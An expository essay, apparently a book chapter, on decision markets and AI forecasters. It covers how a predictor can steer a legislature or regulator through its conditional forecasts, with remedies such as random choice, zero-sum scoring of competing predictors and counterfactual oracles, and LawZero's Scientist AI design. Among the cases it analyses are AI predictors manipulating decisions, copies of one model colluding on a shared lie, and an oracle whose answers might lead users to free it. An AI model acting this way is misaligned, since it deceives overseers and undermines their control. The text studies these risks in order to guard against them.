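A small trial by Kleros, a blockchain arbitration project, bears more directly on selection. Traders bet on how Clément Lesaege would rate various films if he watched them. Kleros' *What the First Foresight Experiment Taught Us About Predicting Clément's Movie Taste* reports that four of the five films he watched scored between 23 and 37. The fifth, *Demolition Man*, was the only film he had picked himself. It scored 76 after its market closed at 61, the smallest error of the five. Kleros says one reason for the errors is that Lesaege is more likely to watch films he expects to enjoy, and it had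 him choose all the candidates for the next session. This explanation fits decision selection bias, but with only five films, the traders may simply have misjudged his taste.

### Proposals designed to exploit the bias

Hanson's view that the bias is rare seems to assume that nobody is trying to produce it. *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* describes how a proposer could produce it in an organisation that passes a proposal if the organisation's tradable token is worth at least 2% more with the proposal than without it. The proposer asks for $600,000 for an advertising campaign before it is clear whether a major exchange will take part. The exchange has a 20% chance of joining. The campaign is worth $1.2 million to token holders if the exchange joins and $100,000 if it doesn't, so the organisation would lose $280,000 on average.

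If the news comes out during trading, the proposal passes mainly when the exchange has joined, in which case the campaign is worth $600,000 more than it costs. In this example, that raises the token's price by 2% in the pass branch, which is enough to clear the hurdle. The calculation deliberately leaves out that the same bias would also let some bad versions of the proposal through, which would lower the price. Still, a proposer gains by leaving important facts unsettled until trading has begun.

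An AI company could do something similar by asking a regulator to approve a new model while a key safety test was still running. The suggested defences are to reject proposals that withhold important information and to count the bets only when the decision is made at random. The first defence requires reviewers everyone trusts, which takes some of the decision away from the market.

### What a legislature or regulator could adopt

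An AI regulator is better placed than a legislature to control timing. It could publish its staff's analysis, stop accepting evidence, measure prices during an announced hour and issue its decision at the end of that hour. To remove the gap entirely, it would have to commit to following the prices, but many regulators are legally required to use their own judgement. A legislature can announce a date for a vote, but it can't stop members from learning things or changing their minds before then.

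Letting insiders trade is harder for both. Trading on a classified briefing would reveal part of it, and a legislator who traded would have a financial interest in her own vote. Publishing a declassified summary before trading closes would be more acceptable, but the bias would remain to the extent that the omitted details influenced the vote.

Few voters would accept deciding at random whether to adopt a national licensing law. A regulator could more plausibly randomise small, repeated decisions, such as which licence applicants receive an additional security audit. Markets that paid out only on those decisions could estimate the effect of the audit, but not the effect of the licensing law, which would change how every company behaves.

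The option to wait suits a legislature well, because legislatures already postpone votes. If the law's drawbacks are equivalent to 10 points of risk, passing it now gives a total of 22.5 + 10 = 32.5 points, and rejecting it gives 35. If the legislature waits for the safety report, it will pass the law after an alarming one, for a total of 46.5, and reject it after a reassuring one, for a total of 15. The average is 30.75, so waiting is the best option unless the delay adds more than 1.75 points. Traders could price all three options, but "reject now" would need a careful definition, since a legislature that rejects a bill in March can pass it in June.

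## How a forecaster can steer a choice made on its conditional forecasts

Traders in a decision market can mislead a legislature without meaning to, but a predictor who knows that the legislature will act on her forecasts may also do so on purpose, because the usual way of scoring conditional forecasts rewards her for it. She publishes a forecast for each branch, but only the forecast for the branch that happens receives a score. Her forecast for the other branch does not affect her score, even if it determines which branch happens.

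This incentive is unrelated to confounding. To isolate it, suppose again that legislators have no evidence of their own about the danger.

### Making the better option look worse

*Decision Rules and Decision Markets* (Othman and Sandholm, 2010) describes the problem with an example that Hudson repeats. A decision maker has two options and takes the one with the higher forecast of success. The first would succeed 50% of the time and the second 25%. The predictor receives a log score, the natural logarithm of the probability she gave to whatever happened. The score is never above zero, and higher is better.

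If she reports both chances honestly, the decision maker takes the first option, and her expected score is

0.5 × ln 0.5 + 0.5 × ln 0.5 = −0.693

If she instead reports 20% for the first option and an honest 25% for the second, the decision maker takes the second, and her expected score is

0.25 × ln 0.25 + 0.75 × ln 0.75 = −0.562

The lie halves the chance of success and improves her score. It is also hard to detect, because only her accurate forecast can be checked against an outcome. If she steered with an unconditional forecast instead, she would have to shade the number that determines her score and so lose some accuracy.

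The same thing can happen with the licensing law if legislators again want it to lower the risk by at least 15 percentage points. Honest forecasts of 22.5% with the law and 35% without it show a reduction of only 12.5 points, so the legislature rejects the law and the predictor's expected Brier penalty is 0.35 × 0.65 = 0.2275. If she overstates the risk without the law as 40%, the reduction appears to be 17.5 points and the law passes. Her expected penalty falls to 0.225 × 0.775 = 0.1744.

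In this case she steers the legislature towards the safer branch, because when both risks are below 50%, the lower one is also more predictable. When both are above 50%, she has an incentive to steer it towards the riskier branch. If the risk were 60% with the law and 90% without it, her penalty would be 0.24 with the law and 0.09 without it. By reporting a risk of 80% with the law, she could make the law look less beneficial than it is and get it rejected, which would raise the risk by 30 percentage points.

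Suppose a single predictor advises a decision maker who always takes the option with the best forecast. Othman and Sandholm proved that no symmetric scoring rule can then ensure that the predictor's best strategy leads the decision maker to the best option and includes an accurate forecast for it. A rule is symmetric if it treats all outcomes alike, as the Brier and log scores do.

When there are two possible outcomes, a symmetric scoring rule gives an honest forecast of 25% the same expected score as an honest forecast of 75%. If the rule also makes honesty strictly best, the expected score of an honest forecast is lowest at 50%. Under any such rule, the predictor would therefore rather be asked about a 25% chance than an even one.

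A market can create a second incentive to steer if it pays each expert for improving on the previous forecast. Chen, Kash and colleagues, in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, describe a manager who will hire whichever of two developers is more likely to finish a project on time. The market gives A a 60% chance and B an 80% chance. An expert agrees about B but believes that A's chance is 70%. She can earn money only by correcting A's forecast, and only if the manager hires A. So she raises A's forecast to 70% and pushes B's below that, and the manager hires A, the worse developer. She prefers A because she thinks the market's forecast for A is wrong, whether or not A is more predictable.

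### Choosing at random

Chen and colleagues remove both incentives by having the decision maker choose partly at random. Every option must have some chance of being chosen, and the predictor's score for the chosen option is

proper score for that option's forecast ÷ probability of choosing that option

An unlikely option rarely counts, but it counts for more when it does, and the two effects cancel. Suppose the legislature follows the forecasts 99% of the time and does the opposite 1% of the time. With honest forecasts it rejects the law 99% of the time, and the expected penalty is

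0.99 × (0.2275 ÷ 0.99) + 0.01 × (0.1744 ÷ 0.01) = 0.4019

If the predictor again reports 40% for the branch without the law, the 99% and the 1% swap, but they still cancel. The lie's only effect on her penalty is to add 0.05² = 0.0025 for inaccuracy, so she does best by being honest about both branches.

This guarantee applies to every option, but only if each one has a positive chance of being chosen. If the legislature would never choose some option, a predictor's beliefs about it can't affect her expected score, so the score can't give her a strict incentive to report them truthfully. Chen and colleagues prove that this is true of every scoring rule.

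The first cost is financial, because the score for an option with a 1% chance is multiplied by 100. A legislature that would normally pay up to $1,000 for a better forecast must be ready to pay $100,000 if that option comes up, and $1 million if its chance was 0.1%. The possible loss grows without limit as the chance approaches zero. For the bill with ten provisions and 1,024 versions, if the legislature spread a total chance of 1% over the versions it doesn't want, the score for each of them would be multiplied by about 100,000.

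*Securities Based Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2021) adapts the method to traded contracts. If the law has a 1% chance of adoption, a contract pays $100 if the legislature adopts the law and an incident follows, and nothing otherwise. Its expected payout is 0.01 × 0.225 × $100 = 22.5 cents, so the price in cents equals the risk in percent. Traders don't need to know the law's chance in advance, as long as they trust that it will be above zero. But almost every buyer loses the whole stake, because the legislature usually rejects the law.

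The second drawback is that the decision maker must sometimes carry out a policy it believes to be bad. Suppose one of a state's options is to bomb a rival's data centres. A 1% chance of starting a war would be far too great a risk to take for better forecasts. If the draw selected the attack, officials would probably refuse to carry it out, and predictors who expected the refusal would treat the 1% chance as zero and lose their reason to forecast the attack's effects honestly. The state could remove the option from the list, but only if it already knew the option was disastrous. If a policy's danger is disputed, the state can't know whether it is safe to include in the draw until it has the forecast.

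Wang and Pfeiffer tested random choice on simple learning programs in *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* (2022). Each of two urns contains either two-thirds or one-third red balls, and the decision maker wants to pick one that is mostly red. The programs draw balls and report how likely each urn is to be mostly red. When the decision maker took the favoured urn 90% of the time and the other 10%, with scores weighted accordingly, the programs quickly learned to report accurately.

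When the decision maker always took the favoured urn, most programs that worked alone still learned to report accurately, although lying would have earned them higher scores. Some learned to talk down the other urn after drawing a red ball, as the expert does in the hiring example. None learned to do this after drawing a blue ball, because only a much bigger lie would have changed the choice. The programs learned by small adjustments, and a lie too small to change the choice only lowered their scores. This result is therefore weak reassurance about a predictor that can work out in advance how large a lie it needs.

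### Paying for results

Another remedy is to give up symmetry and reward the predictor when things go well. Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Decision Scoring Rules*, consider a firm that asks an expert to recommend an action and forecast how well it will turn out. They show that every payment scheme that rewards honesty here amounts to giving or selling the expert shares in the firm's success.

For the licensing law, the legislature could value a future without a serious incident at 1 and a future with one at 0, and subtract 0.15 if the law is in force. The expected value is then 0.65 without the law and 0.775 − 0.15 = 0.625 with it. The legislature offers the expert 100 shares, each of which pays $1 times the value of the actual result. The first share costs 1 cent, the second 2 cents and so on. If the expert recommends rejecting the law, she buys 65 shares, because the next would cost more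 than she expects it to pay. The number she buys reveals her estimate, and owning the shares gives her a reason to recommend the better option. In a formula, an expert who reports a value m receives

m × (actual value) − m²/2

which is highest on average when m is the true expected value. The best she can expect is 0.211 if she recommends rejection and 0.195 if she recommends the law.

The legislature can avoid randomising, but it then learns less from the expert. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that no such scheme can strictly reward honesty about anything beyond the best action, its expected value and the evidence the firm will see before it acts. If the scheme also rewarded an accurate probability for each possible outcome, the expert would again favour actions whose outcomes are easy to predict. The legislature would learn that rejection has a value of 0.65, but not whether this reflects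 a 35% risk of a serious incident or a 20% risk combined with some other burden. If several experts take part, none should be allowed to sell shares short, because an expert who profits from failure has an incentive to give bad advice.

The legislature also has to put its values into a formula. This is easy with a single kind of incident and a single cost, but real laws affect privacy, competition, military strength and much else. Hudson adds that the scheme can fail if an outcome changes the decision maker's values or its ability to report them honestly. This is a serious concern with an AI predictor, because if its reward depends on how satisfied officials say they are, it gains from anything that makes them report more satisfaction, including deception. Part of the appeal of a system that only predicts is that it has no such stake in outcomes.

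### Scoring against a stand-in

The decision maker could also score forecasts against something it will observe whichever option it chooses. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2023) calls this a proxy. In the paper's simplest version, the decision maker has private evidence about the options and asks experts to forecast that evidence instead of the final outcome.

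Suppose a regulator has run a confidential pilot of the licensing scheme at one company. The pilot has a two in three chance of succeeding if the scheme would work nationally, and a one in three chance if it would not. An expert who thinks the scheme has an 80% chance of working should put the chance that the pilot succeeded at 0.8 × 2/3 + 0.2 × 1/3 = 60%. The regulator can work backwards from the 60% to the 80%, then update on the pilot's actual result. A success would raise the odds that the scheme would work from 4 to 1 to 8 to 1, or about 89%. Because the regulator pays the expert according to the pilot's result, she gains nothing by influencing what happens to the law, and the regulator can always choose the best option.

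If the decision maker has no evidence of its own, Wang and Pfeiffer suggest paying one expert a share of the benefits to reveal her evidence and asking the others to forecast that evidence. Alternatively, the decision maker can ask two experts for their evidence and reward them for agreeing, with a correction based on earlier tasks so that they can't profit by always giving the same answer. In simulations of the simplest version, learning programs performed nearly as well as a statistical model with access to all their information.

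All of these versions assume that experts don't collude and that their evidence is independent given an option's true quality. Experts on AI policy mostly read the same reports, which makes independence doubtful. The proxy must also be closely related to the outcome that matters. A pilot at one company can show whether licensing is workable, but it provides little evidence about whether a rival government would respond to a national law by subsidising its own developers.

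### Two predictors in competition

Hudson's solution is to use at least two predictors and subtract the average score of the others from each predictor's own score. The resulting scores always add up to zero. The decision maker can keep a symmetric scoring rule and take the best option every time.

To see why this works, take two predictors, A and B, and the Brier score. Each predictor's expected penalty is again p(1 − p) + (q − p)², where p is the true probability in the chosen branch and q is her report. The first part is the same for both predictors. When B's penalty is subtracted from A's, it disappears:

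(A's report − p)² − (B's report − p)²

Each predictor is rewarded only for her accuracy relative to her rival's, so neither can gain by steering the legislature towards an option whose outcome is easier to predict. Doing so would improve her rival's score by as much as her own.

The remaining possibility is that both predictors tell the same lie. An honest predictor never expects a net score below zero, because no report can be more accurate than the truth. A situation is stable if neither predictor could gain by changing only her own report. Since the two scores add up to zero, both predictors must expect exactly zero in any stable situation. A shared lie is therefore unstable if either predictor could expect more than zero by changing her report.

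Hudson uses an "optimistic" decision maker, who takes the more favourable of the two forecasts for each option, which in the licensing example is the one with the lower risk. Forecasters can tell two kinds of shared lie.

1. Both predictors overstate the risk without the law as 40%, so the law passes. B can switch to the true figure of 35%. The legislature uses the lower number and rejects the law, and A's forecast for the branch that happens is now 5 points off. B gains 0.05² = 0.0025.
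2. Both understate the risk with the law as 15%, so the law again passes. B can correct her figure to 22.5% without changing the decision, because the legislature still uses A's 15%. B gains 0.075² = 0.0056.

Neither lie is stable. Hudson proves that in every stable situation, the decision maker takes the option it would choose if it knew the truth, and all the forecasts for that option are accurate.

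Forecasts for the rejected option need not be exact, but competition between the predictors limits their errors. Suppose the legislature rejects the law, and B has put the risk with the law at 30%. A could then report 20%, just low enough to get the law passed. If the law passed, A's forecast would be 2.5 points off and B's 7.5 points off, so A would gain. In this example, any forecast for the law that is more than 2.5 points off lets the other predictor gain in this way. The errors can be larger when the rejected option is much worse than the chosen one, because a predictor would have to exaggerate more to get it chosen.

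Legislators may find it hard to ignore the less favourable forecast when the two predictors disagree. They can use the average instead, provided their preferences satisfy a standard consistency condition. With three or more predictors, all of them might understate the best option, and one that switched to an honest forecast might not move the average far enough to change the choice. Hudson also considers a decision maker who always picks an option on which the predictors disagree, if there is one. This rule makes honesty strictly best for every option, but tiny errors would produce disagreements across the options and make the choice close to random.

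A better way to get accurate forecasts for several options is to randomise only among those the decision maker would be willing to take. Under suitable conditions, this gives competing predictors a strict incentive to be honest about all of these options, while disastrous ones keep a probability of zero. For example, a legislature could choose at random between a strict and a lax licensing law without giving any chance to starting a war, whereas the method of Chen and colleagues would require it to give every option some chance.

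Hudson also proves that if a symmetric scoring rule and a decision rule together guarantee the best choice and an honest forecast of its outcome, the scoring rule must be zero-sum. Ordinary competition is therefore not enough, because two companies that sell forecasts and are each paid for their own accuracy both gain when a government makes a predictable choice.

### Hudson's experiment

Hudson tested the idea on small neural networks in an artificial environment with eight actions, eight outcomes and eight context variables. Another network, with random settings, determined the true probabilities. A simulated decision maker with random preferences favoured the actions with the best forecasts but sometimes took others. To make steering easy to learn, Hudson let training account for how each forecast would change the decision.

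Networks trained in the ordinary way learned to steer the decision. They became the most accurate about the action the decision maker took, but their accuracy across all eight actions improved early on and then fell sharply. The decision maker's results stopped improving earlier and at a lower level than with zero-sum training. The problem reinforced itself because the worse a network's forecast for some action was, the more it gained by preventing that action, and the less chance it had to correct the forecast.

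Hudson tried two kinds of zero-sum training. In one, a network competed against a copy that made identical forecasts. In the other, the same network produced two forecasts with different parts randomly switched off, so the forecasts disagreed somewhat. In both, accuracy and the decision maker's results improved together.

A second experiment began with networks that had already learned to steer. Training a network against an identical copy reduced steering about as much as training it with no influence on the decision, which is similar to training only on historical data. Training with two different forecasts worked faster and reduced steering further. Hudson suspects this is because the differing forecasts led the decision maker to try a wider range of actions. Switching to the Brier score, averaging the forecasts or using more than two predictors made no major difference.

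The experiment shows that zero-sum training can remove steering that comes from the scoring rule. The networks had no other reason to prefer one action over another, and none of them could plan or communicate.

### What competition assumes

Hudson's theorems assume that all predictors have the same information. Without this assumption, predictors again have the incentive that the expert had in the hiring example. Suppose A knows that the risk with the law is 22.5%, B believes that it is 30%, and both know that it is 35% without the law. If both report honestly, the legislature rejects the law and each scores zero. A can outscore B only if the law passes, so she reports 20%, and the legislature passes a law that it would have rejected had it known the truth. A gains 0.075² − 0.025² = 0.005.

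Hudson suggests further theoretical work on this and notes that the networks with differing forecasts did not become dishonest. In AI governance, the differences in information could be much larger. A company's own system might have access to internal safety tests that no outside system has. A government could require that both predictors receive the same documents, but it would have to know which documents exist.

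Two copies of the same model come closest to having the same information, and Hudson considers the assumption less worrying in that case. But copies are also the most likely to collude. Predictors that aim only to maximize their own scores gain nothing by colluding, because one's gain is the other's loss. If both copies also have the goal of getting the law passed, however, they can both report 40% for the branch without it. The law then passes and each copy scores zero, so misreporting hasn't lowered either score.

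Each copy could still gain 0.0025 by abandoning the lie. But each may reason, like the two legislatures that vote on the same day, that the other will probably make the same decision it does. If both abandon the lie, both score zero again and the law fails. Copies that reason this way would keep lying without communicating. Models from different developers would be less likely to share a preference or reason identically, but they would also have less information in common. A government choosing a pair of predictors therefore has to trade one of Hudson's assumptions against the other.

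### Experts who care which policy wins

A zero-sum score keeps the scoring from giving a predictor an interest in which policy is chosen, but it doesn't remove interests the predictor already has. For example, the companies that build the most capable AI systems would all have a stake in a licensing law, because they would be subject to it.

Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, studies experts who have a stake in the decision their forecasts inform. In his example, a mayor choosing between a park and a banquet hall for a ceremony asks a weather forecaster how likely it is to rain. The forecaster is related to the hall's owner and receives a kickback if the mayor rents it. Boutilier proposes paying the forecaster a proper score minus her own benefit from whatever the mayor decides.

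Suppose the kickback is $500, and the mayor rents the hall if the forecast of rain is above 40%. The forecaster believes the chance is 35%, and her fee is $1,000 times one minus the Brier penalty. If she reports 35%, she expects to earn $772.50. If she reports just above 40%, her expected fee falls to about $770, but she also gets the $500. If the mayor deducts $500 from the fee whenever he rents the hall, lying leaves her about $2.50 worse off than reporting honestly. Boutilier proves that every payment rule that makes honesty optimal for such an expert has this form.

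The expert must also be willing to take part. If she expects the mayor to rent the hall anyway, she may prefer to keep quiet and collect the kickback. To be sure of her help, the mayor must leave her at least as well off as she would be under her favourite decision. Boutilier therefore recommends experts who have little stake in the decision, whose interests are close to the decision maker's, or whom the decision maker can compel to give a forecast.

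The mayor may not know the size of the kickback. If he deducts $450, the forecaster still gains $50 by getting the hall rented. A misreport of size e reduces her expected fee by $1,000 × e², so she would be willing to misreport by up to 22 percentage points. If the fee scale were $20,000 instead of $1,000, she would misreport by at most 5 points. Boutilier derives general limits on misreporting and shows that they also limit the harm, because a small misreport can change the decision only when the mayor is nearly indifferent between the options.

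The sums are manageable for a banquet hall but not for a licensing law. If a regulator misjudged a company's stake by $50 million, it would need a fee scale of $20 billion to keep the misreport within 5 percentage points. Boutilier also assumes that the outcome can be observed whatever the decision. That holds for rain, but nobody can observe the incidents that would have occurred under a law that did not pass. A regulator would therefore have to combine the deduction with one of the other remedies, for example by subtracting a predictor's stake from her zero-sum score.

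With an AI predictor, the regulator may have no figure to subtract. If the system prefers some policies to others, that preference is probably a by-product of training that its developer neither intended nor measured, and it may have no equivalent in money or score. Known conflicts of interest are the easiest to avoid, so a regulator could start by not relying on a company's own model for forecasts about a law that would bind that company.

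## Interventional questions put to an AI predictor about policies and about its own answers

A regulator may be unable to measure which policies an AI system prefers, but the system's developer controls its training and can ask it questions that no market could settle. For example, the developer can ask what would happen if the system gave a particular answer. The intervention in this question is on the forecast, written do(forecast = q), rather than on the law.

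### A forecast that nobody reads

Training a predictor only on forecasts that nobody read amounts to asking it an interventional question in which the forecast is set to "unread". Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, call such a system a counterfactual oracle. As a worst case, they assume that the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent and that at least one possible answer would lead its users to set it free.

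After the oracle answers, a random draw decides whether anyone will see the answer. With a small probability nobody does, which Armstrong and O'Rourke call an erasure. An automatic system then waits for the outcome and scores the answer with a proper scoring rule. In every other case the developer shuts the oracle down with a reward of zero, and only then do people read the answer. The reward is

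I × S(outcome, answer)

where S is the scoring rule and I is 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise. Manipulating readers earns nothing, because the oracle is paid only when it has no readers. Its best answer is the expected outcome given an erasure. Since a random draw causes the erasure, this is also the expected outcome if someone hid the answer from outside.

*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) represents the design as two copies of the world, the actual one and one in which nobody reads the answer. The reward depends only on the second copy, so the oracle has no incentive to influence the first. In a variant from *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021), erasures happen only in the world model the system uses for planning. In *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions* (2019), Armstrong argues that a system that only continues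 sequences and has no reward function can follow the same principle.

The drawback is that the answer can be wrong once people read it. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody saw the forecast, the companies earned 25, 24 and so on down to 0. If people saw it, a company earned 70% of that amount plus 60% of the forecast. A company that would otherwise have earned 6 therefore earned 7.8 after a published forecast of 6. The network's error fell to zero on hidden forecasts but not on published ones. A published forecast of 10.5 would have come true for this company, but nothing in training rewarded the network for finding it.

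In the legislature that follows the winning side, the licensing law has a 10% chance of passing after a forecast below 50% and an 80% chance after a forecast of 50% or more. If the chance without a forecast is 30%, the counterfactual oracle answers 30%, and the chance drops to 10% once legislators read this. If the chance without a forecast is 60%, publishing that figure raises it to 80%. Both answers influence the vote, although the oracle doesn't select them for that effect.

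Leaving out the effect of people reading the forecast can be an advantage when the forecast is a warning. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* points out that people who ask about future risks want forecasts that lead to the predicted harm being prevented. A 35% risk of a serious incident "if nobody reads this" is useful as long as readers don't mistake it for the risk after publication.

Questions about policies are harder. Armstrong and O'Rourke note that the question "will this medical treatment work?" is useful only if someone gives the treatment after an erasure and measures the result. The oracle can learn about the licensing law only from cases where its forecast is hidden and the law is then adopted. If the developer hides one forecast in 20 and the law has a 30% chance of adoption, about one forecast in 67 gives such a case. Even then, the random draw decides only whether people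 read the forecast, and legislators still decide on the law for their own reasons. If they know something about the danger, the oracle learns the conditional risk of 33%, not the interventional risk of 22.5%. To learn the interventional risk, it would need someone to impose the law at random after an erasure.

According to *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, the safety of the design also depends on which counterfactual the developer uses and how the model represents it internally.

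### Why a system's own answer is not evidence

A more useful predictor would report what happens after each answer it could give. To do so, it must not treat its own answer as evidence about the world. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) explains this mistake with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows which box contains the prize and always opens that one, and a model learns from records of the expert's choices. In those records, whenever the expert opens box 1, the prize is in box 1.

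The model then has to choose without knowing where the prize is, so it picks a box at random. If it treats its own choice like one of the expert's, it becomes certain that the prize is in the box it picked. The correct probability is 50%:

P(prize | do(open box 1)) = 1 × 0.5 + 0 × 0.5 = 0.5

The location of the prize is a confounder because it determined both the expert's choice and the result. Ortega and colleagues call the model's error a self-delusion and illustrate it with an imagined fast-food chatbot that randomly says cheeseburgers are on the menu, then treats its own statement as evidence that they are. They propose treating the model's outputs as interventions and inputs from outside as observations, so that the model can learn from the effects of its actions but not from the fact that it took them.

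A policy predictor could make the same mistake. Suppose it usually publishes an alarming forecast after reading an alarming safety report, and therefore publishes one 90% of the time when danger is high and 10% of the time when danger is low. Someone who has not seen the report asks how likely a serious incident would be, without the law, if the predictor published an alarming forecast. Conditioning on the forecast makes high danger 90% likely and gives an incident risk of 55%. But setting the forecast from outside doesn't make the models more hazardous, so the answer should be 35%, ignoring any effect the forecast has on readers.

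Ortega and colleagues also show that it can be a mistake to condition on a desired result and then copy the action that goes with it. Of the 1,000 futures with the confounded legislature, 735 have no serious incident, and the law passes in only 335 of those (46%). A government that asked what usually happens in safe futures would learn that the law fails in most of them, even though the law makes every future safer.

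Conditioning does no harm if the model has observed where the prize is. Otherwise the model needs the right causal diagram, because the records of the expert's choices would look exactly the same if opening a box caused the prize to appear there, and in that case certainty would be the correct response.

### Released answers as part of the world

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) builds on this idea in a technical design for LawZero's Scientist AI. The system assigns probabilities to statements that are either true or false. Its training data distinguishes facts from claims, so "the Earth is flat" enters only as something a named source said. The system is trained to give the probabilities that follow from a broad set of starting beliefs and a fixed dataset. Bengio and colleagues call the predictor disinterested, meaning it can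 forecast the effects of its answers but doesn't choose answers for their effects.

Q(y | x) denotes the predictor's estimate of how likely y is given x, and Q̃(y | x) denotes the answer the system actually releases. The two can differ because the system may withhold or replace an estimate. Releasing an answer is an event, so the list of statements includes entries for the answer, one for each binary digit. People can ask questions about these entries too, and the answers to those questions need their own entries, so the definition builds the list in stages. The predictor can then assign a probability to "the system released a forecast of 80%" in the same way as to "the legislature passed the law".

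Training must also teach the predictor to answer questions of the form

Q(y | x, do(Q̃(a | b) = q))

This is the probability of y if someone set the released answer to a question to q. Setting the answer may change the probabilities of later events but not earlier ones, which prevents the mistake with the boxes. Bengio and colleagues suggest teaching this with examples written in do() notation and with toy situations in which a forecast affects the outcome.

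A released answer should also satisfy a consistency condition:

q = Q(y | x, do(Q̃(y | x) = q))

The predictor must still give the answer q after taking into account that the system has released q. This answer is a fixed point, but the Scientist AI would not need repeated retraining to find it. It would use its model of the world to predict how legislators would respond to each figure.

For the legislature that follows the winning side, an accurate predictor would report the following.

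| Released forecast that the law will pass | Chance that it passes | Risk of a serious incident |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 31.25% |
| 10% | 10% | 33.75% |
| 30% | 10% | 33.75% |
| 60% | 80% | 25% |
| 80% | 80% | 25% |

The counterfactual oracle answers only the question in the first row. The whole table shows that 10% and 80% are both consistent. It has one correct set of entries, even though there is no single correct forecast to release.

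When no answer is consistent, Bengio and colleagues let the system release the one closest to being consistent. For the contrary legislature, that is a forecast just under 50%. The law then has an 80% chance of passing, so the forecast is wrong by 30 percentage points, and the system would do better to withhold it.

### Training without feedback from consequences

A predictor given a Brier score after its answer was released would favour 10% over 80%. Zero-sum scoring is meant to cancel such a reward, whereas LawZero wants a training process without one. In that process, no part of training may reward, penalise or select a predictor because of the consequences of its released answers, whether real, predicted or desired.

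The ban covers choosing between saved versions of the model. Suppose a developer released forecasts from two versions and kept the one whose forecasts turned out better. A version whose forecasts made outcomes more predictable would have an advantage, even if the developer cared only about accuracy. The developer may record what happened after a release, but only as ordinary data for a later training run.

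The formal version of the ban is called consequence invariance. It says that training should treat a predictor the same after possible futures are swapped, provided the swap leaves the past unchanged and the starting beliefs treat it as making no difference. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a marker that moves one step left or right at a time, where the chance of a step to the right equals the released forecast if that lies between 25% and 75%. Every forecast in this range is therefore accurate, so a predictor could drive the marker to position 10 by forecasting 75% whenever the marker is to the left of that position and 25% whenever it is to the right.

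The mirror image of this predictor drives the marker to −10. A consequence-invariant predictor has to be its own mirror image, so if it pushes the marker right at position 5, it must push it left equally hard at −5. It therefore can't drive the marker to 10 from every position. But it can drive the marker to 0, which is its own mirror image, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this gap. They also say that the protection depends on how many such symmetries exist and can be put into words, but they do not analyse this. The passage and failure of a licensing law have different causes and effects, so they are not mirror images, and the marker example is little evidence of whether this protection would extend to policy.

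Bengio and colleagues require this symmetry of the training process, not of every predictor it produces, and they expect it to be difficult to verify from a system's behaviour. Their main theorem bounds the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor. The bound is the largest share of dangerous predictors among randomly initialised ones with similar training losses, multiplied by the factor by which training could increase that share. Nobody can compute either quantity directly. To argue that the bound is small, they assume that serious harm requires many coordinated errors or very large ones. In their illustration, 10,000 safety-critical judgements each have an independent 1% chance of being wrong in the dangerous direction, so the chance that all of them are wrong is 10 to the power of −20,000.

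That argument is less reassuring about legislation, where one small error can be enough to change the outcome. A forecast of 50% instead of 49% raises the law's chance of passing from 10% to 80%.

### Who chooses between consistent answers

The scaffold, a program separate from the predictor, calls the predictor and decides whether to release 10% or 80%. Bengio and colleagues require the scaffold to follow explicit, audited criteria. They say one such criterion can be to prefer the answer with the lower predicted probability of harm. If harm means a serious incident, a scaffold using this criterion releases 80%, and the law probably passes.

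In LawZero's March 2026 overview, Fornasiere and colleagues suggested instead that the choice among consistent forecasts could be made without considering their consequences, for example by favouring the prediction that commits least about the future. If that means the forecast closest to 50%, this rule agrees with the safety criterion here but not when the consistent forecasts are 30% and 95%.

| Rule for choosing | Choice between 10% and 80% | Choice between 30% and 95% |
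|---|---|---|
| Best expected Brier score | 10% | 95% |
| Lowest risk of a serious incident | 80% | 95% |
| Smallest commitment about the future | 80% | 30% |

In the second case, releasing an answer of 30% leaves a 31.3% risk of an incident, and releasing 95% leaves a 23.1% risk. So the two LawZero proposals would lead to different laws although both start from the same honest predictor, and even a rule that ignores consequences would affect the outcome.

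The scaffold therefore moves the power to steer from a training process that nobody can easily inspect to whoever writes and audits the criteria. This is an improvement because opponents of the law can read a written rule, object to it and demand another. But they might reasonably ask why a program should settle a close vote by preferring fewer incidents when the legislature is also supposed to weigh privacy, competition and cost. Bengio and colleagues leave the definition of harm to people and do not claim to know the right one. Control over access matters too. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) describes access to an oracle as a potentially powerful resource and notes that limited computing power forces its operators to choose whom to serve.

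A second part of the system, the guardrail, can withhold an answer. It compares the predicted odds of harm after releasing the answer with the odds after releasing nothing, and blocks the answer if the logarithm of the odds (the log-odds) rises by at least a set threshold. In the first table, releasing the 10% forecast instead of nothing raises the risk from 31.25% to 33.75%. This increases the log-odds by 0.114, so a threshold of 0.1 would block the forecast. The 80% forecast lowers the risk, so it would pass at any threshold.

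Over many bills, the public would see the forecasts that helped laws the system rated as protective, but miss some of the forecasts that hurt those laws. Even if every published forecast were accurate, the selection would still favour those laws. Bengio and colleagues assume that withholding an answer is the cautious option. That makes sense when answering would help someone with a dangerous experiment, but a legislature has to vote whether or not it gets a forecast. If legislators knew the threshold, they could also infer something from the fact that a forecast was withheld.

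### Asking only about the policy

The scaffold has much less to select when people ask what effects the law would have instead of how likely it is to pass. If there are no leaks, each question has only one consistent answer, so the scaffold doesn't have to select among fixed points.

If leaks exist, the predictor can combine both kinds of intervention and estimate Q(H | do(L), do(forecast = q)) for every q. When companies take more precautions after reading a higher forecast, the consistent forecast is 20.5%. Comparing a published forecast with do(no forecast) would also show how much of the risk comes from publication, as with the rival government's subsidies.

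But if the question doesn't specify whether the text is strict or lax, 15% and 30% may both be consistent, and the choice between them again depends on the scaffold.

Less precise answers can also help. Armstrong and O'Rourke describe a second kind of oracle, which may choose only from a short list of answers. Because people always read its answers, Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend questions whose best answer is the same whether or not people hear it. In the example with the companies, "Does the law lower the risk?" is such a question, because the answer is yes whether the risk with the law is 22.5% or 20.5%. "Will the law pass?" is among the worst questions when legislators follow the winning side, because the oracle can make either answer true by giving it.

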